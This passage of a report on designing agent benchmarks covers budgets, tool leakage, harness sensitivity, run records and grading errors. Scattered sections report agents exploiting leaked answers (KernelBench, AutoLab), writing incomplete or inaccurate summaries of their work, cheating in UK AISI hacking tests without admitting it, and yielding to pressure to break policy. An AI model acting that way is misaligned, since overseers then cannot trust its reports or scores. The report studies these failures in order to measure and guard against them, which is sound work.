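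### Budgets, stopping rules and versions

A budget of 20 calls is ambiguous unless the specification defines what counts as a call. Wang and colleagues allow 20 steps in their main experiments and include submitting the answer in their step counts. Nine of their eleven models averaged fewer than ten steps, so the limit probably ended few of those models' runs. But Sehgal and colleagues' agent divides an investigation among several workers, each with its own limit, and in one set of 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at that limit. If a report omits the budget, readers can't tell whether an agent stopped looking or ran out of calls. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends reporting the budget along with the tokens, cost and time used, and keeping the budget fixed in a controlled comparison.

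The stopping rule covers every way a run can end, including those the tester didn't intend. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, 1,354 of 1,602 runs stopped cleanly, 224 ran out of space for text, and the rest ended in an error or in the middle of a tool call. Of the runs that stopped cleanly, 47.4% succeeded, compared with none of the others. Removing the unfinished runs from the results would have made the weakest systems look better than they were. Two models had the same text limit, but one exceeded it in 52.8% of runs and the other never did. Readers therefore need to know how many runs were unfinished and how the tester scored them.

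Versions identify the exact software that the other entries describe. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, records the exact package and version of each tool because outside programs can give different results after an update. A label such as "latest" is not enough, since its owner can attach it to new software. A *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the contents, changes whenever the software does. Without the version, a reader can't know whether two scores came from the same test.

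### Enough evidence, but no giveaway

A tool interface can be completely specified and still make a bad test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist requiring that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. For a test of investigation, this means the tools must be *sufficient*, so that permitted calls can reach every required evidence item within the budget. They must also be *non-leaking*, so that no tool gives away the answer. Zhu and colleagues found problems with task design or setup in seven of the ten popular benchmarks they examined.

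A tester can check sufficiency with a short script that uses only the tools and the names it has already received. For the payment failure, the script starts with `payment` from the complaint, gets `order` and `order-db` from `get_dependencies`, and then finds the rejected write and the setting. This script would fail on the 100-line defect. The script should run through the same harness as the agent, because the harness may truncate results that the tool returned in full. Outside limits can also break sufficiency. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, rate limits on requests to the websites made some tasks impossible.

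Leakage is harder to define, because a good tool is supposed to reveal something. `get_config` shows that the order database is read-only, but the agent has to work out which component to check, and the tool returns that setting among many others without flagging it. If `get_status("payment")` returned "blocked: order-db is read-only", one obvious call would solve the case. A tool named `check_read_only` would be nearly as bad, since its existence suggests the answer. Leaks can also come from outside the tool list, such as from a folder named after the fault. Wang and colleagues leave the faulty component and the cause out of each complaint, and they hide the fault plan and the stored responses from the agent.

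The same care must apply to anything the evaluation software leaves where an agent can reach it. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast code for graphics processors, once left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines another benchmark, AutoLab, and traces the shortcuts in 19 of the 24 tasks that had them to hidden data or faults in the grading software. Some agents solved these tasks without using the shortcuts, but a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents doing so.

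### Files, a live system or a snapshot

The specification also has to include the source of the tools' responses, which can be a fixed set of files, a running system, or a *snapshot* (a stored set of tool responses from one real occurrence of the fault).

| Environment | What the agent can do | Comparability of runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static files | Search and analyze material that someone else collected | High: every agent gets the same files | Low |
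| Live system | Query the system, change it and see the effect | Lower: the same fault can develop differently | High for every run |
| Replayed snapshot | Choose tools and targets, within the stored queries | High: the same query gets the same response | High to build, low to reuse |

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses live systems for 90 problems. The agent can read metrics, logs and records of requests passing between services, and it can run commands that change the system. It submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair. The grader checks whether the system has recovered, which would not be possible with static files or a snapshot. *SREGym* also adds harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself, and the agent has to tell these apart from the real fault.

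Testing on a live system is slow because someone has to deploy it, start the traffic, cause the fault and clean up for every run. Five agents tested three times on each of 90 problems would need 1,350 deployments. If setup and cleanup took 20 minutes per run, they would add up to 450 hours, not counting the time the agents spend working. A snapshot benchmark would need 90 successful captures, however many agents it tested.

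Live runs are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues point out that the same fault can vary in severity, length and reach from one live run to the next, depending on traffic and on which programs share a machine. One agent may therefore get an easier incident than another. Repeating the runs makes the averages more reliable, but it doesn't give two agents the same observations. The variation is useful, however, for testing how an agent copes with unpredictable conditions.

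Snapshots limit what an agent can query but give every agent the same conditions. Wang and colleagues store about 1,700 responses for an average TrainTicket case, so an agent has many queries to choose from, but a sensible query may go unanswered if it is unusual. A snapshot suits the payment failure because the task is to explain the fault and the evidence trace needs stable observations. If the agent also had to restore payments, the tester would need a live system.

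### What benchmark papers disclose

Few published benchmarks give this much detail. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) began with two scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The two reports had used different harnesses, the official harness had since changed, and an afternoon of reading didn't settle which score to cite. The audit covered the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, along with their public code. For each field, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

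| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper got full marks for its harness, mainly because none gave a digest of the test environment. Without this extra field, the agent benchmarks' mean would be about 0.36, so the gap comes from the fields that both groups share, especially cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the extra field pulls the mean down, but their own figures don't support that.

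The audit is a pilot. One person scored every paper in a single pass, and several decisions were close. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness, but that field could have counted as not applicable because the paper tested models without an agent harness. The scores measure what the papers disclose, so a careful experiment can score low if it is poorly written up.

Even full marks would not be enough for a test of investigation. The template that Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide for future reports lists the tools by name, such as `bash`, `edit` and `submit`, alongside the maximum number of steps and a digest. A tester could fill in every field without mentioning that `get_logs` returns at most 100 lines.

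## Checking how much the score depends on the interface

A complete specification still describes only one interface. Even if readers know every detail of the five tools for the payment failure, they can't tell whether a model that scored 60% with them would do as well if the tools had different names or argument formats.

### What a gap between two models can mean

Suppose model A correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 incidents and model B diagnoses 55, both with those five tools. A may be the better investigator, or B may have learned a different tool-call format in training and lost cases because the harness rejected its calls. The score depends on the model, the harness and the environment together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. One of their examples is a tool call with a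 stray comma, which a strict harness counts as a failure and a lenient one repairs and runs.

A simple model separates the possibilities. Write the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

$$s_{m,h} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{m,h},$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a* is the model's general strength, *b* is how easy the harness is for everyone, and *c* is how well this model fits this harness. The gap between two models in the same harness is then

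$$s_{1,h} - s_{2,h} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1,h} - c_{2,h}).$$

Using one harness for both models cancels *b* but leaves the difference in fit. A tester can measure that difference only by running the models in more than one harness.

### The same tasks through different interfaces

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much scores depend on the interface, using eight models that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard actions. They kept the same 55 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and used 126 versions of the harness, which differed in the form of the actions, the way the model wrote them, the history it could see, and the number and size of the screenshots.

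One comparison changed only the form of the actions. The model had either separate tools for clicking, dragging and typing, with positions in pixels, or a single tool that took the action type as an argument, with positions on a grid from 0 to 999.

| Model | Separate tools | Single tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 28.9 | 81.6 |

Kimi leads Qwen by 58.8 points with separate tools and trails by 48.9 with the single tool. Averaged over the two interfaces, the models are only 4.9 points apart, so nearly all of either gap comes from how well each model suits the interface. A tester who tried only one interface would have reported a decisive win for whichever model it suited. The comparison used one run per task, but the same pattern appears in the averages across 18 matched pairs of harness versions, where separate tools raised Kimi's score by 38.5 points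 and lowered Qwen's by 34.5.

Much of Qwen's loss came before it could start on the task. In one run, it had to insert an audio file into a presentation and sent the click position as `x=[780], y=[126]`, although each coordinate had to be a plain integer without brackets. The harness rejected three such attempts without explanation and scored the run as zero. Repeated format errors ended 20 of Qwen's 55 runs with separate tools and 2 with the single tool.

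When Zhao and colleagues had the harness explain the error, Qwen produced a valid action within three attempts in 98.7% of such cases. It is less clear how much of the lost score this restores, because the matched comparison of scores covers only the single-tool interface, where Qwen already did well. The gains there were 1.5 to 4.4 points.

Models differ a lot in how sensitive they are. Leaving out the top and bottom tenth of its 126 results, GPT-6 Astra scored between 84.3 and 94.2, while Claude Fable 5 scored between 52.5 and 88.3. To put average performance and stability into one number, Zhao and colleagues compute a Harness Index for each task and average it over tasks:

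$$\text{HI} = 100 - \sqrt{(100 - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where *μ* and *σ* are now the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores on that task across harnesses. A model that gets 50 in every harness has an index of 50. One that gets 100 in half of them and 0 in the rest has the same mean but an index of about 29. Kimi K3 scored 95.9 in its best harness and has an index of 38.2. The index depends on which harnesses go into it, so it is useful for comparing models within one study, but not across studies.

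The amount of history an agent sees matters especially for investigation. When the harness replaced the full history with short notes on the agent's past actions, all eight models did worse, by 6.7 to 24.5 points on average. With only such notes, an agent working on the payment failure might no longer see the rejected write it had found three calls earlier.

Applying the same limit to every model can also affect some models more than others. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept a set of synthetic office tasks fixed and raised the number of tools shown to the model from 8 to 128. Success fell by an average of 12.3 points across 21 combinations of model and settings. Most of the loss was due to a cap of 1,024 tokens on each reply, which some models used up before making their first tool call. In the six combinations that hit the cap most often, making it sixteen times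 larger reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. The grader had attributed 849 failures to tool selection, but the agent had called no tools in any of those runs, and the cap had cut it off in 838 of them.

### Finished products as harnesses

The harnesses in those studies were experimental. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses that people use daily, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In each harness, the models attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, three times at each of three effort settings. One model was missing from one harness, so the total was 84,600 attempts.

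The models ranged from very weak to very strong, and the best and worst were typically 47.9 points apart within a single harness, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harnesses for a single model. Among the five models with the highest averages, the typical gap was larger between harnesses (9.6 points) than between models (7.9 points).

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
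|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | **65.3** | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | **64.7** |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | **65.3** | 60.0 | **63.0** | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | **63.0** | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

Three different models come first in at least one harness, but some of their leads are too small to mean much. Each score is an average over 900 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the score would vary between repeats of the full set with a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 points. Claude Fable's 0.6-point lead in Hermes could therefore easily be chance, while its 6.4-point lead in Claude Code probably isn't.

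Koc and colleagues did not publish error estimates. They also caution that changing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software at the same time. The table therefore can't show which part of Claude Code suits Claude Fable.

### Tool calls or code

An agent can also act by writing a program instead of sending one tool call at a time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks in which a simulated user shares images and asks the agent to do something in phone apps, such as add products to a shopping cart. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 7.7 points higher with code, and that of the largest Qwen 3.5 model was 6.6 points higher. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2 points, and Kimi 2.6 did better with tool calls. Repeated runs had a standard deviation below 1.3 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gains for Claude and Qwen but could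 explain GPT-5.4's. The two interfaces also differed less than this description suggests, because one of the available tools ran code.

Ma and colleagues then merged the 511 tools into as few as 30 without removing any functions. Success rates barely changed, but Qwen went from 50.4 steps per task to 61.4, while GPT-5.4 went from 27.8 to 23.3. Under a tight step limit, the merger could therefore have helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Qwen.

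Letting an agent write code changes how much it can do within a budget even more. To investigate the payment failure, an agent could write one short program that fetches the log of every service and prints only the lines that contain "rejected". If the harness counts that program as one call, the agent can search far more logs on the same budget than one that requests each log separately.

### Renaming the tools

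A tester can also probe the interface by changing only the names in it. This is most useful for agents trained to imitate the tool calls in a strong model's recorded runs. If the test uses the same tools as those runs, a high score could mean that the agent has learned what the tools do, or only which words to produce.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PIPE to tell these apart. "Trajectory-SFT" means training on recorded runs. PIPE replaces the names of the available actions in 16 test environments, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. The actions work as before, and the agent still gets a full description of each one. The results below come from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

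| Model and environment | Trained on recorded runs? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebShop | No | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| AgentLM-70B, WebShop | Yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | No | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | Yes | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

Training seems to have improved Qwen3-8B by five points when it is tested with the original names, but with new names the trained version does worse than the untrained one. In the run records, agents kept using the old names long after they should have stopped. In one WebShop run, the action `click` had become `press`, and the agent kept sending `click` although the environment's messages listed only `find` and `press` as valid.

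Gains from training sometimes held up better when the names changed. In a different version of WebShop, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 10.8 to 86.4, and the model still scored 80.4 with synonyms and 84.7 with symbols. Synonyms are a fairer test than symbols, because symbols can be hard for reasons unrelated to this training. On the first version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini, which was not trained in these runs, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols but only to 34.2 with synonyms.

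Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. For each task, they counted the uses of the old name and of the synonym, added one to each count, and divided the first by the second. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. An agent with no preference gets about 1, and one that uses the old name nine times per task and never the synonym gets 10. This measure can't replace the renaming test. AgentLM-70B's mean ratio was 9.9 on ALFWorld, where synonyms lowered its performance by only five points, but 0.9 on WebShop, where they ruined its performance.

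Most of these models are small or old, and so are those in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a more informative harness makes trained agents less brittle. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on ALFWorld by trial and error, with rewards for success, in three harnesses. The sparest gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle one added a list of the tools that were valid at each step, and the richest also had fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. They then tested the agents after renaming all 13 tools and merging them into 5.

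With one of the two training methods, the score of the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the richest harness fell 17.3 points when the tools changed, from 86.9% to 69.6%. The models trained in the middle and sparest harnesses lost 45.2 and 47.8 points. In the sparest harness, 81.2% of calls had an invalid format, compared with 4.3% in the richest. The failing agents often used tool names, such as `GoToLocation`, that were in neither set of tools.

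Kim and colleagues credit the result to training in an informative harness. But each agent also used its own harness during the test, so the agent trained in the richest one had better descriptions of the new tools. The experiment doesn't show how much the training and the descriptions each contributed. A tester also can't simply copy the richest harness into a test of investigation. The simulator works out its list of valid tools from the true state of the game, and a similar list for the payment failure might tell the agent where to look.

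### One standard harness, or each model in its own

Researchers disagree about how to deal with the interface's effect on scores. Zhu, Sun and colleagues want a single standard harness for comparing models, with numbered versions and a public process for changing it. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. They point out that one harness may now give the model a 200-word prompt about output format while another gives it 2,000 words with worked examples and a planning procedure, and evaluators report both results as the model's skill with tools.

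To show that a standard is feasible, they cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, which covers nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. HAL moved several benchmarks onto one shared harness, where the same model could score quite differently than in a benchmark's own harness. Ma and colleagues also used one harness for their main comparison, for the same reason, but acknowledge that the results don't show the best each model could do.

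The opposing view is that each model should run in the harness people use it with, because a company choosing an agent to diagnose its payment failures will get the model and the harness together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept this for choosing products, but they object to using a product such as Claude Code or Codex as the common harness for all models, since its maker has tuned it to its own models. *ShellBench* only partly supports this objection. Claude Fable 5.2 did far better than its rivals in Claude Code, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better in Hermes than in Claude Code, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse in Codex than in three of the other harnesses.

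A standard harness shows which model does better in that harness, while testing each model in its own harness shows which complete agent does better. Neither isolates the model's ability to investigate. The case for a single standard goes too far because an interface can suit one model's training better than another's. With either of the two interfaces that Zhao and colleagues compared, a standard harness would have been perfectly controlled and still produced a gap of about 50 points that the other interface reversed. The practical remedy is to use several standard harnesses and trust a ranking only if it holds in all of them.

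In an investigation benchmark, testing each model in its own harness can give the agents unequal access to the evidence. For example, one product might search all the logs at once while another returns 100 lines per call. The tester can let prompts and memory handling vary, but should connect every harness to the same underlying tools and data.

### A procedure for testers

The first step is to build a second interface to the same evidence. For the payment failure, a tester could rename the tools or merge them into one.

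| Original | Renamed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| `get_dependencies(service="payment")` | `list_callees(component="payment")` | `inspect(what="dependencies", target="payment")` |
| `get_logs(service="order")` | `read_events(component="order")` | `inspect(what="logs", target="order")` |
| `get_config(component="order-db")` | `show_settings(component="order-db")` | `inspect(what="settings", target="order-db")` |

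Each interface should return exactly the same results, in the same order and with the same limit of 100 lines. Before any agent runs, the script that checks whether the tools are sufficient should reach all three evidence items through each interface.

Each model then attempts every incident several times with each interface, under the same budget. It is best to alternate between the interfaces, because if they are run in separate blocks, anything else that changes between blocks could look like an effect of the interface. Zhao and colleagues ran some of their conditions in separate blocks and treat those comparisons as descriptive for that reason.

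The report should give both scores for each model and any change in the ranking. Suppose two models attempt 100 incidents five times with each interface and get the following average scores.

| Model | Original | Merged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 54 | −8 |
| B | 58 | 60 | +2 |

If repeated runs of the same model with the same interface have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each change is

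$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{2^2}{5}} \approx 1.3.$$

Model A's drop is more than six times that, so it is real, but Model B's gain could be chance. Model A went from leading by 4 points to trailing by 6, a change of 10 points with a standard error of about 1.8. The tester therefore can't say which model is better without naming the interface.

Checking how much the score depends on the interface requires repeated runs. In one of Zhao and colleagues' configurations, three runs of the same model on the same 55 tasks gave scores from 70.5 to 83.0, so comparing just two runs could have shown a 12-point difference even though the interface had not changed. Counting the incidents whose result flipped has the same problem. In two checks by Xu and colleagues, repeated runs under identical conditions disagreed 12.1% and 17.5% of the time. They also cite a study by Liu and Han in which changing the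 harness flipped as many tasks as rerunning the test with the same harness.

When the interface changes the scores, the tester should check the run records for rejected calls and cut-off replies before concluding anything about how well the models investigate. If model A lost its 8 points because it kept writing `target=["order"]`, a clearer error message may recover them, and the tester can rerun both models with that message. If A made valid calls and still looked in the wrong places, the difference is part of the result, and the tester should report both rankings. A tester who can't run everything twice can use the second interface on a random subset of the incidents, which is enough to detect a reversal as large as the one between Kimi and Qwen.

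## Recording what the agent did

People need the run record to find out later why a score changed or what an agent observed. The record can show this only if it has the right fields and the software around the agent writes it.

### The contents of a run record

These three entries come from a run on the payment failure, using the tools specified earlier.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
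| Time of call | 10:02:11 | 10:02:19 | 10:02:31 |
| Requested by | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Call | `get_dependencies(service="payment")` | `get_logs(service="order", contains="rejected")` | `get_config(component="order-db")` |
| Exact result shown to the model | `order` | `13:52:40 order-db rejected write`; older lines left out: 0 | `max_connections=200`, `read_only=true` |
| Error | None | None | None |
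| State before / after | `7c1e` / `7c1e` | `7c1e` / `7c1e` | `7c1e` / `7c1e` |

The entries show E1, E2 and E3 in turn. The call times are when the calls were made during the run, while the stored system stays fixed at 14:05. The state field holds a shortened digest of the stored data. The digest never changes here because the tools only read data, so a different value would indicate an unexpected side effect.

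The recorded tool result has to be the text that reached the model. The harness that Sehgal and colleagues repaired had truncated thousands of tool results before the model saw them. A reader given only the full results would have wrongly concluded that the agent had received all of that evidence. Storing the full result separately helps, because a reader can then see what the harness removed.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct it. They also prove a simple result about missing fields. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to settle a question, and *R<sub>i</sub>* the fields recorded in entry *i*. If

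$$\exists f \in F \ \text{ such that } \ f \notin R_i \ \text{ for every relevant entry } i,$$

then the record can't settle the question, however many entries it has. They had company rules in mind, such as whether a person approved an email before an agent sent it, but the same applies to evidence items. If a tester saves space by dropping tool results, a thousand calls to `get_logs` can't establish E2.

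At the start of each run, the harness should record the instructions, the tool descriptions, the initial state, and the versions of the model, harness, tools, data and grader. At the end, it should record the final answer, the final state and the reason the run stopped. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds the grader's input, rubric and decision to this list, because the grader is often a source of error too.

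The state matters most when the agent changes something. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a refund agent that reports success. To check the report, a reader has to know whether the money moved exactly once and whether any other order changed. The sequence of events also matters. If a coding agent edits the program after running the tests, the test results describe an earlier version, which may behave differently from the one the agent delivered.

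Leaving one kind of observation out of the run record can change a grader's verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that removing screenshots flipped 12 verdicts by one judge model and 13 by another. Without the screenshots, the judges also caught only about half as many cases where a benchmark had wrongly failed an agent.

### Why the agent shouldn't write it

Most agents end with a summary of their work, which is easier to read than a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the tool calls in 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the agent's work.

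A summary can leave out actions without being false, and the method exaggerates the omissions because each statement could match only one action. An agent that ran the tests thirty times and wrote "I ran the tests" got credit for one run. The study also doesn't give a usable rate of false statements. Of 99 statements checked by hand, the judge model found support for 66 and the human coder for 36, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. Their results do show that summaries omit too much to replace the log. Summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan, which is when a reader most needs an independent record.

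Some summaries are wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found, not of all sessions. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues recommend tying each status report to the commands that ran, the changes to the files and a check of the resulting state. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) also distinguishes a claim of completion from a record of execution.

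For the payment failure, the harness should therefore write the entry for `get_config` when it passes the result to the model. If no such entry exists, the grader should treat E3 as unobserved, even if the agent reports that it checked the database's settings. The agent should not have permission to edit the record.

Later readers may also need assurance that the tester hasn't changed the record, particularly when a company publishes scores for its own model. The software can give each entry a digest that also covers the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks the chain after it. A digital signature then lets an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it. However, a file with an intact digest can still belong to another run. In Gao's test of 48 altered or relinked views of stored evidence, checking digests alone missed 36 faults of this general kind.

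### Written reasoning is also a claim

Many models write out their reasoning before each tool call. An agent might write, "I have confirmed that the order database is read-only." Like the final summary, this sentence is text the model generated, and it doesn't establish that the agent saw the setting or that the setting determined its answer.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, distinguishes between links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterward, and links that the agent declared. The software records the call to `get_config` and its result. A grader's judgment that the result supports the diagnosis is an inferred link. The agent's statement that it relied on the result is a declared link, which the survey treats as the weakest kind.

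Experiments give good reason for caution about relying on a model's own account of what it did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models whose answers depended on a hint mentioned relying on it less than 20% of the time. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap when it looked for rule-breaking in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning. When asked whether they had cheated, they called the action wrong less than half the time. AISI had an automated monitor read the actions along with the reasoning, so it didn't depend on the models to report their own cheating.

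An agent's written reasoning can influence what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When the researchers gave the agent the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs with one small Qwen model and 41 of 104 with another. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The reasoning as a whole affected the action, but a reader couldn't have found the part responsible by looking for the sentences about the lock.

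There may also be a gap between an agent's reasoning and its stated decisions. In the social simulations of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning before them. According to the paper, a crude method of extracting conclusions from the text can distort the measured gap.

Testers should still save whatever reasoning they can get, labeled as the agent's own text. If an agent writes that it is guessing, or that it has found the benchmark's answer file, that is a strong reason to examine the run. The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

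### Errors in the recording and grading software

A record written by software can be wrong too. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used only published files to recompute results from two carefully maintained leaderboards, HAL and the tau2-bench leaderboard.

On HAL's airline tasks, a general-purpose harness called the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling, a harness written for the benchmark, by 13 points across nine models. The comparison covered the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The gap was caused by the grader, which ran only if the agent called a tool that ended the conversation or the simulated user replied with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited without either. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of its runs, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, and the software stored the ungraded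 runs as failures.

When Liu applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded runs, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that require only reading, which an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, even if it has read nothing. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%, but all 23 newly passed runs did contain the required change. The Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, down from eight.

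The second error matters even more for a process score. The grader found the correct end state by carrying out the reference solution in the same simulated environment, which added the grader's actions to the agent's list. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete reference solution, so a tester who compared it with an evidence trace could conclude that the agent had investigated perfectly. The extra actions are also hard to remove. Liu at first looked for them only at the end of each record and missed 73 runs that had them in the middle.

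The largest error came from rescoring old runs. tau2-bench lets testers apply new grading code to saved runs, and the code has to rebuild the simulation in which each run took place. For four files of telecom tasks, the code did not detect that the agent had worked without a simulated user, because it checked for only one agent name. It then rebuilt the simulation without the user's tools, and every replayed call to them failed. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The program printed warnings about individual calls but reported the new scores as normal.

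Even a correct update to a benchmark can change its rankings. After an announced fix to the grading of tau2-bench's banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Scores from before and after the fix are not directly comparable because they were graded differently.

Liu proposes checks that need only a few lines of code each.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded runs counted as failures | Report the share of runs that reached the grader |
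| Grader's actions listed as the agent's | Label each action with who produced it, and run the reference solution separately |
| Faulty re-grading of old runs | Name the grader's version, publish scores before and after, and stop if too many replayed results differ |
| Some model calls counted twice in HAL's costs | Count each response once, and print the ratio of the two totals |

HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors within five weeks and added notices to their site. As of November 3, 2026, they had not changed the archived records or the published numbers, and a notice on a web page doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the files. Liu therefore also suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive. Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are, but many agent benchmarks have features that can contribute to them, such as a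 grader that waits for a particular ending.

*EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing agents that operate computers, uses the stored evidence to check whether each run was valid, then scores only the valid runs. So a missing screenshot or a fault that failed to start doesn't count against the agent.

### The argument for analyzing the logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent benchmark on outcome scores alone. A company that relies on such a score assumes that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will use it safely. The score alone cannot show whether these assumptions are true. For instance, an agent may have copied a fix from a project's later history, or a capable agent may have failed because a tool was missing.

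Their main evidence comes from 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They measured how often an agent solved a task in all five attempts. They then looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used judge models to examine the run records and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

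These averages imply that the faulty tasks had a score of only about 1.6%, since

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%.$$

An increase in the score was predictable, because the search began with tasks that agents had failed. The evidence for the corrected score is therefore the hand check, not the size of the increase. The finding is still serious, because anyone using the original score would have blamed the agents for failures caused by broken tasks.

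The records also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had roughly the same success rate. On 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks isn't enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. Liu's audit supports this, since the faults it found came from interactions between parts that each made sense alone. Even if only results matter in real use, a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may not work in the next system. If a model judges long records, its judgments must be evaluated too. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this method is imperfect, but argue that spotting a particular behavior in a record is easier than carrying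 out the task.

The argument is convincing even for tasks where an outcome score is enough, because a tester still needs the record to know that the grader ran. But the argument also depends on the record being accurate. If an analyst had studied HAL's airline records before Liu's audit, some of the findings would have reflected the grader's behavior rather than the agent's.

### When missing evidence turns a score into a range

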